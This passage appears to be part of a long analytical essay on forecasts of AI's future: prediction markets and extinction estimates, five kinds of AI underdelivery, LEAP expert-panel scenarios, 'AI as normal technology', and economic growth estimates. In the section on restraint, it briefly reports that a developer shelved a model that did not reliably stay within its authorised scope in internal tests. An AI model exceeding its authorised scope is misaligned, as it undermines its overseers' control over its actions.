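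A more likely explanation is that very little money is staked in these markets. In a thin market, meaning one with few traders and small sums, a single person can move the price a long way and nobody has much reason to move it back. Trades in the market with the December prices totaled 9,931 units of play money, and one visible purchase made up 2,000 of that. In *Which AI future will we get?*, the price of AI-Fizzle, the outcome in which AI disappoints, was 20 percent, 6 percent and 0.7 percent at different times within about seven months of 2025. The highest of these implied probabilities is almost thirty times the lowest.

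This problem is worse because both markets run until 2150. Nobody trading now can expect to collect, and nobody will collect if humanity dies out. When one user asked what the point of betting was, another answered that a trader might expect the price to rise. Such a trader is forecasting other traders' opinions. The person who created the older market warned that it is "as much an opinion poll as a prediction market" and planned to let the market's own probabilities guide the final ruling, so traders are partly forecasting the price itself. Metaculus has more participants and an earlier date, 2050, so its figures deserve somewhat more weight, but they are still the opinions of 245 self-selected people about categories with unclear boundaries.

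### Do such probabilities mean anything?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on any of the figures for extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they go through the ways a forecaster could justify a probability. An insurer can count how often similar houses have burned down, but there is no set of similar cases for extinction by AI. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from physical theory, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which can deserve trust if the forecaster has a good record. But these records come from fairly common events, so they are little evidence of skill with rare ones. An observer would need hundreds of comparable events to tell a forecaster who correctly says 1 percent from one who wrongly says 0.01 percent,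 and human extinction can happen at most once.

Some critics argue that probability estimates of AI risk make guesses look more precise than they are, and that governments should choose policies that make sense across a wide range of beliefs about the risk. The spread of survey answers strongly supports them, and Hanania concludes from it that outsiders have no consensus to trust because the field can't agree on anything. Grace and colleagues say that their survey participants are experts in AI research rather than forecasting, and that nobody should treat the predictions as a reliable guide to the truth.

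Defenders of the numbers reply that governments can't put off deciding. Whether a government allows a technology or restricts it, it is acting on some view of the danger, and a stated probability at least lets others see and challenge that view. Even a very rough number can be useful. A commenter on Hanania's article argued that a 2 percent and a 17 percent chance of extinction call for much the same response, since either is far too high and the aim would be to reduce it by a few orders of magnitude. That is a good reply to someone who says that disagreement between 2 and 17 percent makes the estimates useless, but not to someone who thinks the true figure might be one in a million. The stronger part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is the argument that nobody can rule out a figure that low.

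It helps to check the same forecasters on questions that have since been settled, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in 2025 for the short-term questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, but both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of that happening by 2025, and experts 8.6 percent. The forecasters most worried about extinction were not clearly better or worse at the short-term questions than the least worried.

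This result makes the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38 percent for extinction look less authoritative, because they misjudged the speed of AI progress, and a forecaster who expects weak AI will naturally expect little danger from it. But being wrong about a mathematics competition doesn't establish that they were wrong about extinction, which also depends on how such systems behave and what people do about them. The worried and unworried forecasters were also similarly accurate, so the test gives no reason to prefer either group's p(doom).

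The dispute over the chance of extinction matters more for deciding how much to spend on prevention than for estimating whether the future will be better on balance. Estimates of 0.1 and 10 percent differ by a factor of 100, but the corresponding chances of avoiding extinction are 99.9 and 90 percent. Someone estimating whether the future will be better on balance will probably lose more accuracy on the neutral and moderately bad outcomes, to which the researchers in 2022 gave more than a third of their probability.

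## What underdelivery means and how likely it is

In 2022, AI researchers gave good outcomes a 50 percent chance, but that estimate assumed very capable AI. The play-money prices for AI-Fizzle are too erratic to show how likely underdelivery is. The probability is hard to estimate partly because "AI disappoints" can describe at least five situations, and some of them could easily occur without the others.

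### Five ways to fall short

The most literal kind of underdelivery is a stall, in which AI systems stop getting more capable. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) treats a plateau at about today's level as plausible, along with slower, steady and accelerating progress. Observers can easily declare a stall too early, because old tests can't measure further progress once systems score near 100 percent.

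Capable systems may also spread slowly, or spread widely and add little to what people produce. One measure of spread is the share of American working hours assisted by generative AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel's median expert expects this share to reach 18 percent in 2030, up from about 4.1 percent in November 2024. The median expert also sees a 25 percent chance that it will be below 9 percent. Output needs a separate measure, because people can spend many hours with AI and produce no more than before.

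Investors can lose money even if the technology works and spreads. In "Open Frontier", one of five futures in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), businesses move to cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The leading developers' valuations fall in 2028, although many people use AI and the economy gains modestly from it. West Virginia University's *From the AI Frontier* (2026) described a similar pattern in August 2026, with new and more capable models alongside a Nasdaq sell-off that it attributed to cheap Chinese competition. By itself, this autumn's fall in AI shares is evidence only of underdelivery to investors.

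Governments or developers may also hold AI back. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Customers may be as disappointed as if progress had stalled, but the capability exists and someone could release it later.

Finally, AI may arrive later than promised. The leaders of the main AI companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, but Murphy and colleagues found that most of their panel rejects such early dates. A ten-year delay could ruin a company that borrowed to build data centres, but it would matter much less to whether the world of 2050 is better.

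Each kind needs its own test and date. These are possible ones:

| Kind of underdelivery | Test | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | The best AI system does no better than the best of October 2026 on newly written tests | End of 2030 |
| Slow spread | People use generative AI in less than 9 percent of American working hours, or productivity grows no faster than before | End of 2030 |
| Investor losses | Money that went into AI companies by 2026 has earned less than the wider stock market | End of 2030 |
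| Restraint | A law or a developer's decision has kept a working system out of general use for more than a year | End of 2030 |
| Delay | No AI system matches people across all cognitive work | End of 2029 |

### LEAP's three scenarios

Many of LEAP's forecasts, including those for catastrophe, are conditional on slow, moderate or rapid progress by the end of 2030. Those given slow progress apply to underdelivery only if the slow scenario describes a disappointment.

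All three scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. An ability counts if some system can perform it cheaply and reliably, even if regulation or custom keeps it out of use. Cheaply means the computing costs no more than a suitable professional in 2025 would earn in the same time. Reliably usually means at least as reliably as the people who do the work. The scenarios therefore can't show whether AI spreads slowly or investors lose money.

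In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, but people still do the difficult work. In the rapid scenario, it writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, finishes years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The moderate scenario falls in between. Panelists choose the scenario that matches best overall, since AI may advance quickly in some areas and slowly in others.

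### The slow scenario in October 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute wrote the slow scenario in 2025 as its least ambitious picture of the end of 2030. Bouchard (2025) reproduces the text in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, so readers can compare the scenario's main items with the present.

| Area | Slow scenario, end of 2030 | October 2026 |
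|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews literature as well as a capable PhD student, but rarely finds new, workable solutions to hard problems | Overtaken in mathematics, probably not in laboratory science |
| Software | Handles about half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person eight hours | Overtaken on test tasks, less clear for real jobs |
| Customer service | Resolves most complaints | Disputed |
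| Writing and music | Writes respectable short stories, needs heavy human rewriting for novels, and makes short songs as good as a major label's | Hard to settle by testing |
| Personal assistance | Matches a competent assistant on clear tasks of up to an hour, and books a week's family holiday | Close, with doubts about reliability |
| Cars | No car drives itself everywhere and in all conditions | Still true |
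| Household robots | Make coffee and empty the dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Not clearly reached |
| Factory robots | Do precise, repetitive work such as handling silicon wafers | Already common in 2025 |

The best evidence on software comes from METR, a research organisation that measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The Government Office for Science reports that this grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. On METR's tasks, AI passed the slow scenario's mark nearly five years early. But those tasks have clear goals and answers that a computer can check, which many freelance jobs don't. The Government Office for Science also warns that the measure doesn't imply equal autonomy in other kinds of work. A 50% success rate is also low for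 anything important.

AI has gone further in mathematics. The median expert surveyed by Murphy and colleagues expected AI to score 75 percent by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a PhD student several days. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of the hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The experts' question seems to have concerned the three easier tiers, so their forecast now looks about four years too slow. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many have proofs that a computer can check, though OpenAI said the others could contain errors. Even if some of them fail, it is no longer accurate to say that AI "rarely" solves hard mathematical problems.

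AI in the home has moved much more slowly. Bouchard noted in December 2025 that forecasters on Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress, didn't expect robots that could do such chores until mid-2032. Office assistance is harder to judge. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science still described its low case for 2030 as AI that performs like a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks but needs people to step in from time to time.

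AI has therefore surpassed the slow scenario in software and mathematics but has not clearly reached it in the home. A panelist in 2030 could still choose "slow" as the best match if robots disappoint and everything else stops about now, but far fewer possible futures fit that scenario best than in 2025. Forecasts that assume slow progress are still useful for describing a weaker AI, but a forecaster who applies them to a total stall should remember that they assume more capable AI.

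### The 28 percent figure

The first LEAP paper reported that the average expert gave slow progress a 28 percent chance and rapid progress a 23 percent chance, which leaves 49 percent for moderate progress. It described the slow scenario as a plateau near current levels with few improvements. That seems to understate the scenario, which includes robots that can empty dishwashers.

Bouchard mainly objected that the slow scenario assumes far too much progress. He called it nearly artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AGI outright, and said the lowest option should have been one where AI stagnates or improves only modestly until 2031. He also suspected an anchoring effect, in which people take the options in front of them as a guide to what is reasonable. As evidence that presentation can matter a lot, he cited a 2023 survey by the same institute. The median estimate of the chance of human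 extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered with a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as being struck by lightning.

Connacher Murphy, the paper's first author, replied that panelists had to choose the best match, so a world with less progress than the slow scenario still counts as slow. He said the question was not meant to capture extreme possibilities, which LEAP covers better with other questions, and that more scenarios would have made a long survey longer. Some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. Another reader found this baffling, given what the scenario requires in software and customer service.

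Murphy seems right that a forecaster who expected a stall could answer the question sensibly. But his defence also means that "slow" covers both a complete stall and the fairly capable AI described in the text, so the 28 percent can't be an estimate of either one alone. Nor does his defence resolve the worry about anchoring. Measuring that effect would require a second version of the question with a lower bottom option.

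The 28 percent, like the 23 percent for rapid progress, is a predicted share of panelists that the paper first reported as a probability. Bouchard compared the question with asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that an Icelandic volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will agree by then on whether it has, so a forecaster should answer 100 percent if they think an eruption slightly more likely than not, and 0 if they think it slightly less likely.

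Nobody can recover the probability of slow progress from the published average. The paper's reading would work if the whole panel were going to agree in 2030 and each expert reported an average over the possible votes. An expert who gives slow progress a 28 percent chance would then answer 28 percent. But if the panel is going to split between the scenarios whatever happens, the same answer mostly reflects how much the expert thinks the panelists will disagree. The real panel will probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

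Murphy defended asking for a predicted vote because it lets the institute reward accuracy on a question that has no official answer. He also agreed that the paper should say "best matching", and the institute has since corrected its wording. Neither the 28 nor the 23 percent belongs in a calculation as a probability.

### The Technological Richter Scale

LEAP's question about the Technological Richter Scale is a better source for the chance that AI disappoints, because respondents give probabilities directly. Nate Silver, a writer on forecasting, proposed the scale in his book *On the Edge* to rank inventions by their effect on society. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the definitions in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*.

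The scale rates the size of a technology's impact from 1, a half-formed idea, to 10, a technology that begins a new epoch for the planet. It is logarithmic, like the earthquake scale, so each level stands for about ten times the impact of the one below. A 5 is a commercial success that matters within its category, such as a leading brand of windscreen wipers. Level 6 runs from Post-it notes at the low end to the video recorder at the high end. Level 7 is for the leading inventions of a decade, from credit cards to social media. Cars, electricity and the internet are 8s, and fire, the wheel and the printing press are 9s. The rating doesn't depend on whether the impact is good or bad, and Silver also puts nuclear weapons at 9.

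In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel where AI would be on this scale by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance to level 8, 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10. That leaves about 30 percent for level 7 or below. For superforecasters, the remainder is about 35 percent.

The probability of underdelivery depends on what people expected. If they expected another internet, it is 30 percent. If they expected something on the scale of the printing press or beyond, as the heads of the AI companies tend to, level 8 would also be a disappointment, and the probability rises to 65 percent.

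Expectations have gone up. Among the panelists who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. If the scale were exact, the experts' increase would mean roughly 1.6 times the impact, and the superforecasters' about 2.5 times. Still, 74 percent of these panelists stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

thezvi would put the chance of level 7 much lower. He wrote when GPT-4 was typical of the best models, and argued that even those would take AI to level 8 once costs fell and people learned to use them properly. By his definition, AI would have fizzled if it proved "only internet big". When he asked his Twitter followers whether models one generation better would be enough to reach level 8, only 45 percent agreed. Since AI has improved a great deal since then, his argument depends less on future progress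 than it did. It still depends on people changing how they work.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject numerical estimates of extinction risk, have also made the best-known case that AI's effects will come slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) presents AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and predicts that its large economic and social effects will take decades. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", and both are 8s on Silver's scale, so the word isn't meant to belittle AI.

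The argument depends on the steps between an invention and its effects. Narayanan illustrates these steps with software in slides for *AI as Normal Technology*. Language models are a new capability, and an AI code editor is a product that uses it. Some early adopters then make simple apps with the editor, and much later, after wider adaptation, software might become highly personal. Better models speed up the first step, but the later ones depend on habits, laws and organisations. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it.

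The two men therefore don't expect a stall. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they were puzzled that readers had moved toward their view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. They predict gradual effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should count as evidence for or against their view.

They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before they answer, less than 1 percent of users chose one on any given day. In a survey by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who consulted a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. These figures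 are old by the standards of AI, and they are more evidence of a slow start than of a permanent limit.

The guide makes a few testable predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor said the world in 2027 would look much like it did in 2025. They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. This casts some doubt on the persuasion prediction, but giving to charity isn't clearly against a donor's interests, so the prediction hasn't yet been refuted.

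Narayanan and Kapoor grant in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems. Companies are now openly working toward this. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars for it. Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor think that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the technology, such as regulation. That seems right about hospitals and courts, but it is less convincing about software and mathematics, where an AI system can do much of the work without anyone else having to change.

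Two critics object to the name "normal technology". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan as expecting gradual progress over a few decades to something very like AGI, which could replace people in much of what they do, and argues that "normal" is the wrong word for that. In a 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oviliahelens suspects that the essay is popular because people would like it to be true. If the first reading is right, Narayanan and Kapoor are forecasting that AI will arrive later and spread more slowly than AI companies promise, not that it will fail. They say their expectations about jobs are toward the more aggressive end of the range among economists.

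### Slow Burn

The UK government's low scenario, "Slow Burn", adds details that forecasters can watch for. The Government Office for Science scores each of its scenarios from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties. "Slow Burn" gets the lowest score for capability, adoption and job losses, 3 for international cooperation and market openness, and 4 for security.

In this future, progress slows after 2028 as computing power runs short, current designs reach their limits, and developers can't get enough good data about specialised work. AI still writes almost all code by 2030 and beats experts in fields where a computer can check the answer. People remain better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended problems. Firms use AI widely but give it little freedom to act alone, because it is unreliable, legal liability is unclear and the public is opposed. As a result, it adds very little to growth. Most job losses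 are in junior and routine work.

There is also a market correction in 2028. Credit tightens and many start-ups collapse, but the largest technology companies cope and the UK avoids a recession. By 2040, AI's economic legacy might resemble that of computers and communications technology in the 1990s. Or researchers might find a new design that restarts progress after the apparent stall of 2030 and catches institutions unprepared.

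Slow Burn has more advanced software than LEAP's slow scenario but more limited robots, which stay in factories and other controlled settings. The Government Office for Science says that even its lowest capability score means systems substantially better than those of 2026. Open Frontier has the same capability score as Slow Burn but a score of 3 for adoption, and in it AI causes considerable job losses and serious security problems. AI can therefore have large effects even if technical progress is weak. The Government Office for Science gives no likelihoods for any of its scenarios.

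### Is AI meeting expectations?

AI capabilities have mostly exceeded forecasts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index, on which the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, slightly above the trend since 2024. In spring 2026, the median expert on LEAP's panel forecast that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 percent success. While the survey was open, METR's longest measurement rose from 1.5 hours to 3 hours and 6 minutes, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, nearly reaching the year-end forecast.

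Adoption by companies is growing more slowly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) puts the share of American firms that use AI at 22 percent, up from 18 percent eight months earlier. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of companies with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year before. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. Profits usually lag behind investment, so growing use without more widespread effects on profit could be a sign of either slow success or failure at this stage.

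Software developers adopted AI early, so their results may show what other fields can expect. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads didn't rise to match (described by MIT Sloan, September 2026). This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account well, because writing code became faster but something else then limited how much useful software reached people.

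The evidence is similar for research on AI itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote over 80 percent of the company's new code in May 2026. A specialist told Der Spiegel (2026) that developers still have to check that code line by line, because the models too often invent something that doesn't work, and that people still decide which parts of a system to improve. In an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, and newer models have come out since. Still, the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much faster research goes, because research involves more than writing code.

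The Government Office for Science reports that sales at OpenAI and Anthropic have multiplied year after year, and that ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025. But the largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and West Virginia University noted in August 2026 that Anthropic was rationing access to Claude because it had run out of computing power. The shortage is a sign of strong demand, but customers may not pay enough to cover the cost of meeting it.

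### How likely each kind is

A complete stall from now until the end of 2030 looks unlikely, with a probability of perhaps 5 to 10 percent. This range is a judgement, not a survey result. It is low mainly because capability measures show no slowdown yet and developers can still get more out of existing models by building better products around them. It is not much lower because the OECD considers a plateau plausible and Slow Burn describes limits on computing and data.

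Slow spread is more likely, especially wide use with little extra output. The median expert's forecasts imply a 25 percent chance that people use AI in less than 9 percent of working hours in 2030. That probability may now be too high, because the survey showed panelists a starting figure of 2 percent, which the researchers who produced it later raised to about 4 percent. The evidence on profits and software releases suggests that the bigger risk is heavy use with little extra output by 2030.

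Delay, measured against the companies' own dates, is the most likely of the five. In the spring 2026 survey, AGI meant a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree such a system exists before 2100, and, if so, a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20 percent chance by 2039, which leaves roughly an 80 percent chance that AGI in this sense comes at least ten years after the companies' latest date, or never. These results are only approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

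Other forecasters expect it much sooner. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of fast AI progress, reported in 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for one milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. That is less demanding than AGI, but the LEAP panel has been too cautious about AI before, so 80 percent is probably somewhat high.

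Investor losses and restraint are harder to estimate, because they depend on prices and on decisions by a few companies and governments. Either could happen while the technology continues to improve. The five kinds of underdelivery overlap, so their probabilities can't be added together to get the overall chance. The chance that at least one happens is at least as high as the chance of delay, which is well above one half. The chance that AI matters no more than social media by 2040 is about 30 percent, based on the LEAP experts' figures.

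## Benefits expected under slow and rapid progress

Even if AI matters no more than social media, the world could still improve for other reasons. Forecasts of AI's benefits are therefore easy to misread. For example, a forecast that incomes will rise by 2050 covers everything that affects incomes, and AI may account for only a small part of the rise.

### What the LEAP panel expects

The broadest recent forecasts come from the tenth wave of LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. Panelists forecast health, income and life satisfaction for different rates of AI progress up to 2030. The table shows the median expert's answers next to recent levels. Dashes mark slow-progress figures missing from the institute's summary, which gives them only for health and life satisfaction.

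| Measure | Recent level | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years (2023) | 85 years | 95 years |
| Yearly growth in advanced economies, 2050 | About 2% | – | 5% |
| Yearly growth in emerging and developing economies, 2050 | 4.4% (2025) | – | Close to 6% |
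| Average payment US chatbot users would need to go without for a month, 2030 | About $450 (forecast for 2026) | – | $1,500 |
| Average life satisfaction worldwide, 0 to 10, 2040 | 5.44 (2025) | About 5.5 to 5.6 | About 5.5 to 5.6 |

Every figure in the slow column is at least slightly better than the recent level. Deaths from the three diseases fall by 34 percent, and Americans live six years longer. So even someone who expects AI to disappoint has reason to expect a healthier world than today's. Rapid progress would save over a million more lives a year by 2050 and add another ten years of life by 2100.

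The forecasts for life expectancy look less impressive when compared with past gains. American life expectancy rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023. The slow forecast adds 6 years over the next 77 years, less than half as much, which could happen without any help from AI. Even the 16 years expected under rapid progress are only slightly more than medicine and rising living standards achieved without modern AI. Later gains may be harder to achieve, but the median expert clearly doesn't expect an end to disease.

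Many forecasters also doubted that treatments discovered by AI would do much in the near term to reduce deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria. They argued that these deaths persist because of poverty and inadequate health systems, which a new drug doesn't fix. Several thought AI could help indirectly, by making the worst-affected countries richer. If AI would reduce deaths in this way, the forecast of 500,000 deaths depends on poor countries getting a good share of the economic gains.

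The payments people would want for giving up chatbots measure a benefit that economic statistics mostly leave out. Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's output, counts what people pay for a product, and many people pay little or nothing for a chatbot. The forecast of $450 a month comes to $5,400 a year. Experiments in 2019 found a yearly value of $3,648 for digital maps, $8,414 for email and $17,530 for search engines, though the methods differ, so the comparison is rough. At $1,500 a month, or $18,000 a year, chatbots would be worth about as much to their users as search engines were.

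The average payment is a poor guide to the typical user's, because a minority of heavy users raise it a lot. Panelists with low forecasts expected newer, lighter users to bring the average down. The average may also overstate the benefit to society. A worker whose competitors all use a chatbot might demand a large payment to give it up alone, even if everyone could give it up together and be no worse off.

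### How much of the gain is due to AI

LEAP has no scenario in which AI stops developing, so the table doesn't directly show AI's contribution. The slow scenario comes closest, but it still assumes AI that can do many day-long programming jobs. The difference between the two columns shows what experts think faster progress would add, though faster progress may not cause all of that difference. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which used the same scenarios to study the American economy, warns that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways too.

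For economic growth, existing forecasts can partly stand in for the missing scenario. If AI progress is slow, the median economist in the study expects the American economy to grow by 2.0 percent a year in the late 2040s. Two published long-run forecasts for about the same period are 1.3 and 1.6 percent. The difference of 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points might be what economists expect AI to add even if progress is slow. But the economists in the study may also be more optimistic than the forecasters about everything else, and the published forecasts may already include some effect from AI.

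These long-run forecasts are low because growth was likely to slow anyway. Liu and McKibbin (2025) found that existing studies generally forecast that growth in world income per person will keep falling, for reasons that include ageing populations, weaker investment and stagnating education. According to Búsqueda's *La economía mundial se encamina a un auge impulsado por IA*, the World Bank estimates that global productivity grew 1.4 percent a year in the 2000s and 1.1 percent a year in the 2010s, and that it will grow about 0.8 percent a year this decade without a major technological change.

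AI could therefore do a lot of good without growth ever speeding up. If growth would have fallen from 2.4 to 1.6 percent without further AI but instead stays at 2.4 percent, AI has added 0.8 percentage points a year, even though growth is unchanged from today. The World Bank (2026) describes an optimistic case in which AI makes the 2030s the strongest decade for global growth since the 1970s. In its less optimistic case, according to Digital Watch's *World Bank says AI may reshape global growth trajectory*, the gains would not fully reverse the slowdown. That would disappoint investors but still be a benefit compared with a world without further AI.

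### Growth forecasts from five groups

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took about eight hours on average. Participants forecast American economic growth under each scenario and also without assuming any particular rate of AI progress.

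For the late 2020s, the median forecast without such an assumption was about 2.5 percent a year in every group. That is barely above the 2.4 percent average for 2021 to 2025, but higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts the researchers used for comparison, which were all close to 2 percent. The groups disagree more about the late 2040s, especially if AI progress is rapid. The table combines the two groups of AI professionals, as the study mostly does.

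| Group | No assumption about AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy professionals | 3.0% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| American public | 2.8% | 2.2% | 4.5% |

No group's median forecast for growth under slow AI progress is far below the recent average, let alone close to zero. Economists expect growth to be half a percentage point lower under slow progress than they otherwise would. Even under rapid progress, they expect only 3.5 percent, less than the 4.06 percent the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. But the population was growing faster then, so growth per person might be higher under rapid progress than it was during the post-war boom.

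The economists forecast modest growth even though they don't expect AI to stall. On average they gave slow progress a 38.6 percent chance, moderate 47.4 percent and rapid 14.0 percent. Their most common explanation was that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, falling immigration, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Some raised the possibility that rapid progress could itself hold back growth, through social unrest or worse. Their growth forecasts therefore already reflect some of AI's harms, and subtracting those harms later would count them twice.

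The median LEAP expert forecast 5 percent growth for advanced economies, well above the economists' 3.5 percent for the United States, though both groups assumed the same rapid scenario. The LEAP forecast is closer to the AI professionals' 5.3 percent. LEAP's experts also include computer scientists and people from AI companies, which may explain much of the difference. The LEAP medians also leave out a lot of uncertainty. The median LEAP expert saw a one-in-ten chance that, under rapid progress, growth in advanced economies would be at least 10 percent in 2050.

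Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among experts about long-run growth remained when they asked everyone to assume the same AI capabilities. By their summary, *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) holds instead that experts disagree about growth mostly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. If Karger and colleagues are right, someone who knew exactly what AI could do in 2030 would still be very unsure how much richer it would make people.

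The survey's main weakness is that only 121 of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted took part. They adjusted the economists' answers for experience and continent, which made little difference to the results, but they can't learn from such adjustments what the people who ignored the invitation think.

### What a growth difference adds up to

A difference of one or two percentage points in annual growth becomes large over decades because it compounds. An economy that produces 100 units a year today would produce 100 × 1.02²⁵, or about 164 units, after 25 years of 2.0 percent growth, the economists' forecast for slow progress. With 3.5 percent growth, their forecast for rapid progress, it would produce 100 × 1.035²⁵, or about 236 units. The economy would therefore be 44 percent larger under rapid progress than under slow progress, and people would be considerably richer than today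 in both cases.

The example assumes that the higher growth starts immediately. LEAP's 5 percent forecast is for 2050 itself, so applying it to every year before then would be a mistake. Karger and colleagues let growth change gradually and compared rapid progress with the economists' overall forecast instead of their slow-progress forecast. Under rapid progress, the American economy in 2050 is 25 percent larger than in the overall forecast, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion.

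### From automated tasks to output

Economists can also calculate AI's effect on output from the tasks it is able to do. The calculation below uses invented round numbers.

1. Estimate how much of the economy's work AI could do or speed up, for example 20 percent.
2. Estimate how much of that work businesses will find it profitable to give to AI within ten years. If it is a quarter, AI affects 5 percent of all work.
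3. Estimate the savings on that work. If AI cuts labour costs by 28 percent, and labour is half of total costs, the saving is 14 percent.
4. Multiply the share of work by the saving. Five percent × 14 percent is 0.7 percent, so after ten years the economy gets 0.7 percent more output from the same labour and equipment, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

Total factor productivity is the output from a given amount of labour and equipment. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to its growth, the same figure that the invented numbers above give. According to Karger and colleagues' summary, he argued that most of the tasks AI could then affect were either of low value or ones it couldn't yet do reliably.

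The point about reliability is weaker now that AI can complete far longer software tasks than it could in 2024. The point about low value still partly holds, because AI has so far succeeded most in fields such as software, which are only part of the economy.

A 2025 OECD estimate is much higher: AI adds 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in countries whose economies are highly exposed to it. Labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with Acemoglu's. Different inputs can still explain a difference of this size. If businesses use AI for 20 percent of all work instead of 5 percent, and save 20 percent on that work instead of 14 percent, the same formula gives a 4 percent rise in output over ten years, or about 0.4 percentage points a year. That is nearly six times the result with the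 lower inputs.

Other estimates are just as sensitive to their inputs. Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, an older forecast, assumed that AI could eventually automate about 25 percent of labour tasks in advanced economies, and expected it to add 0.4 points to American growth by 2034. Cunningham lists higher estimates of 1.5 points, which the same two Goldman Sachs economists published in March 2023, and 2.8 points, which Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek published two months later. A lower projection, made in 2025 using the Penn Wharton Budget Model, is that AI would raise American output by only 1.5 percent in total by 2035.

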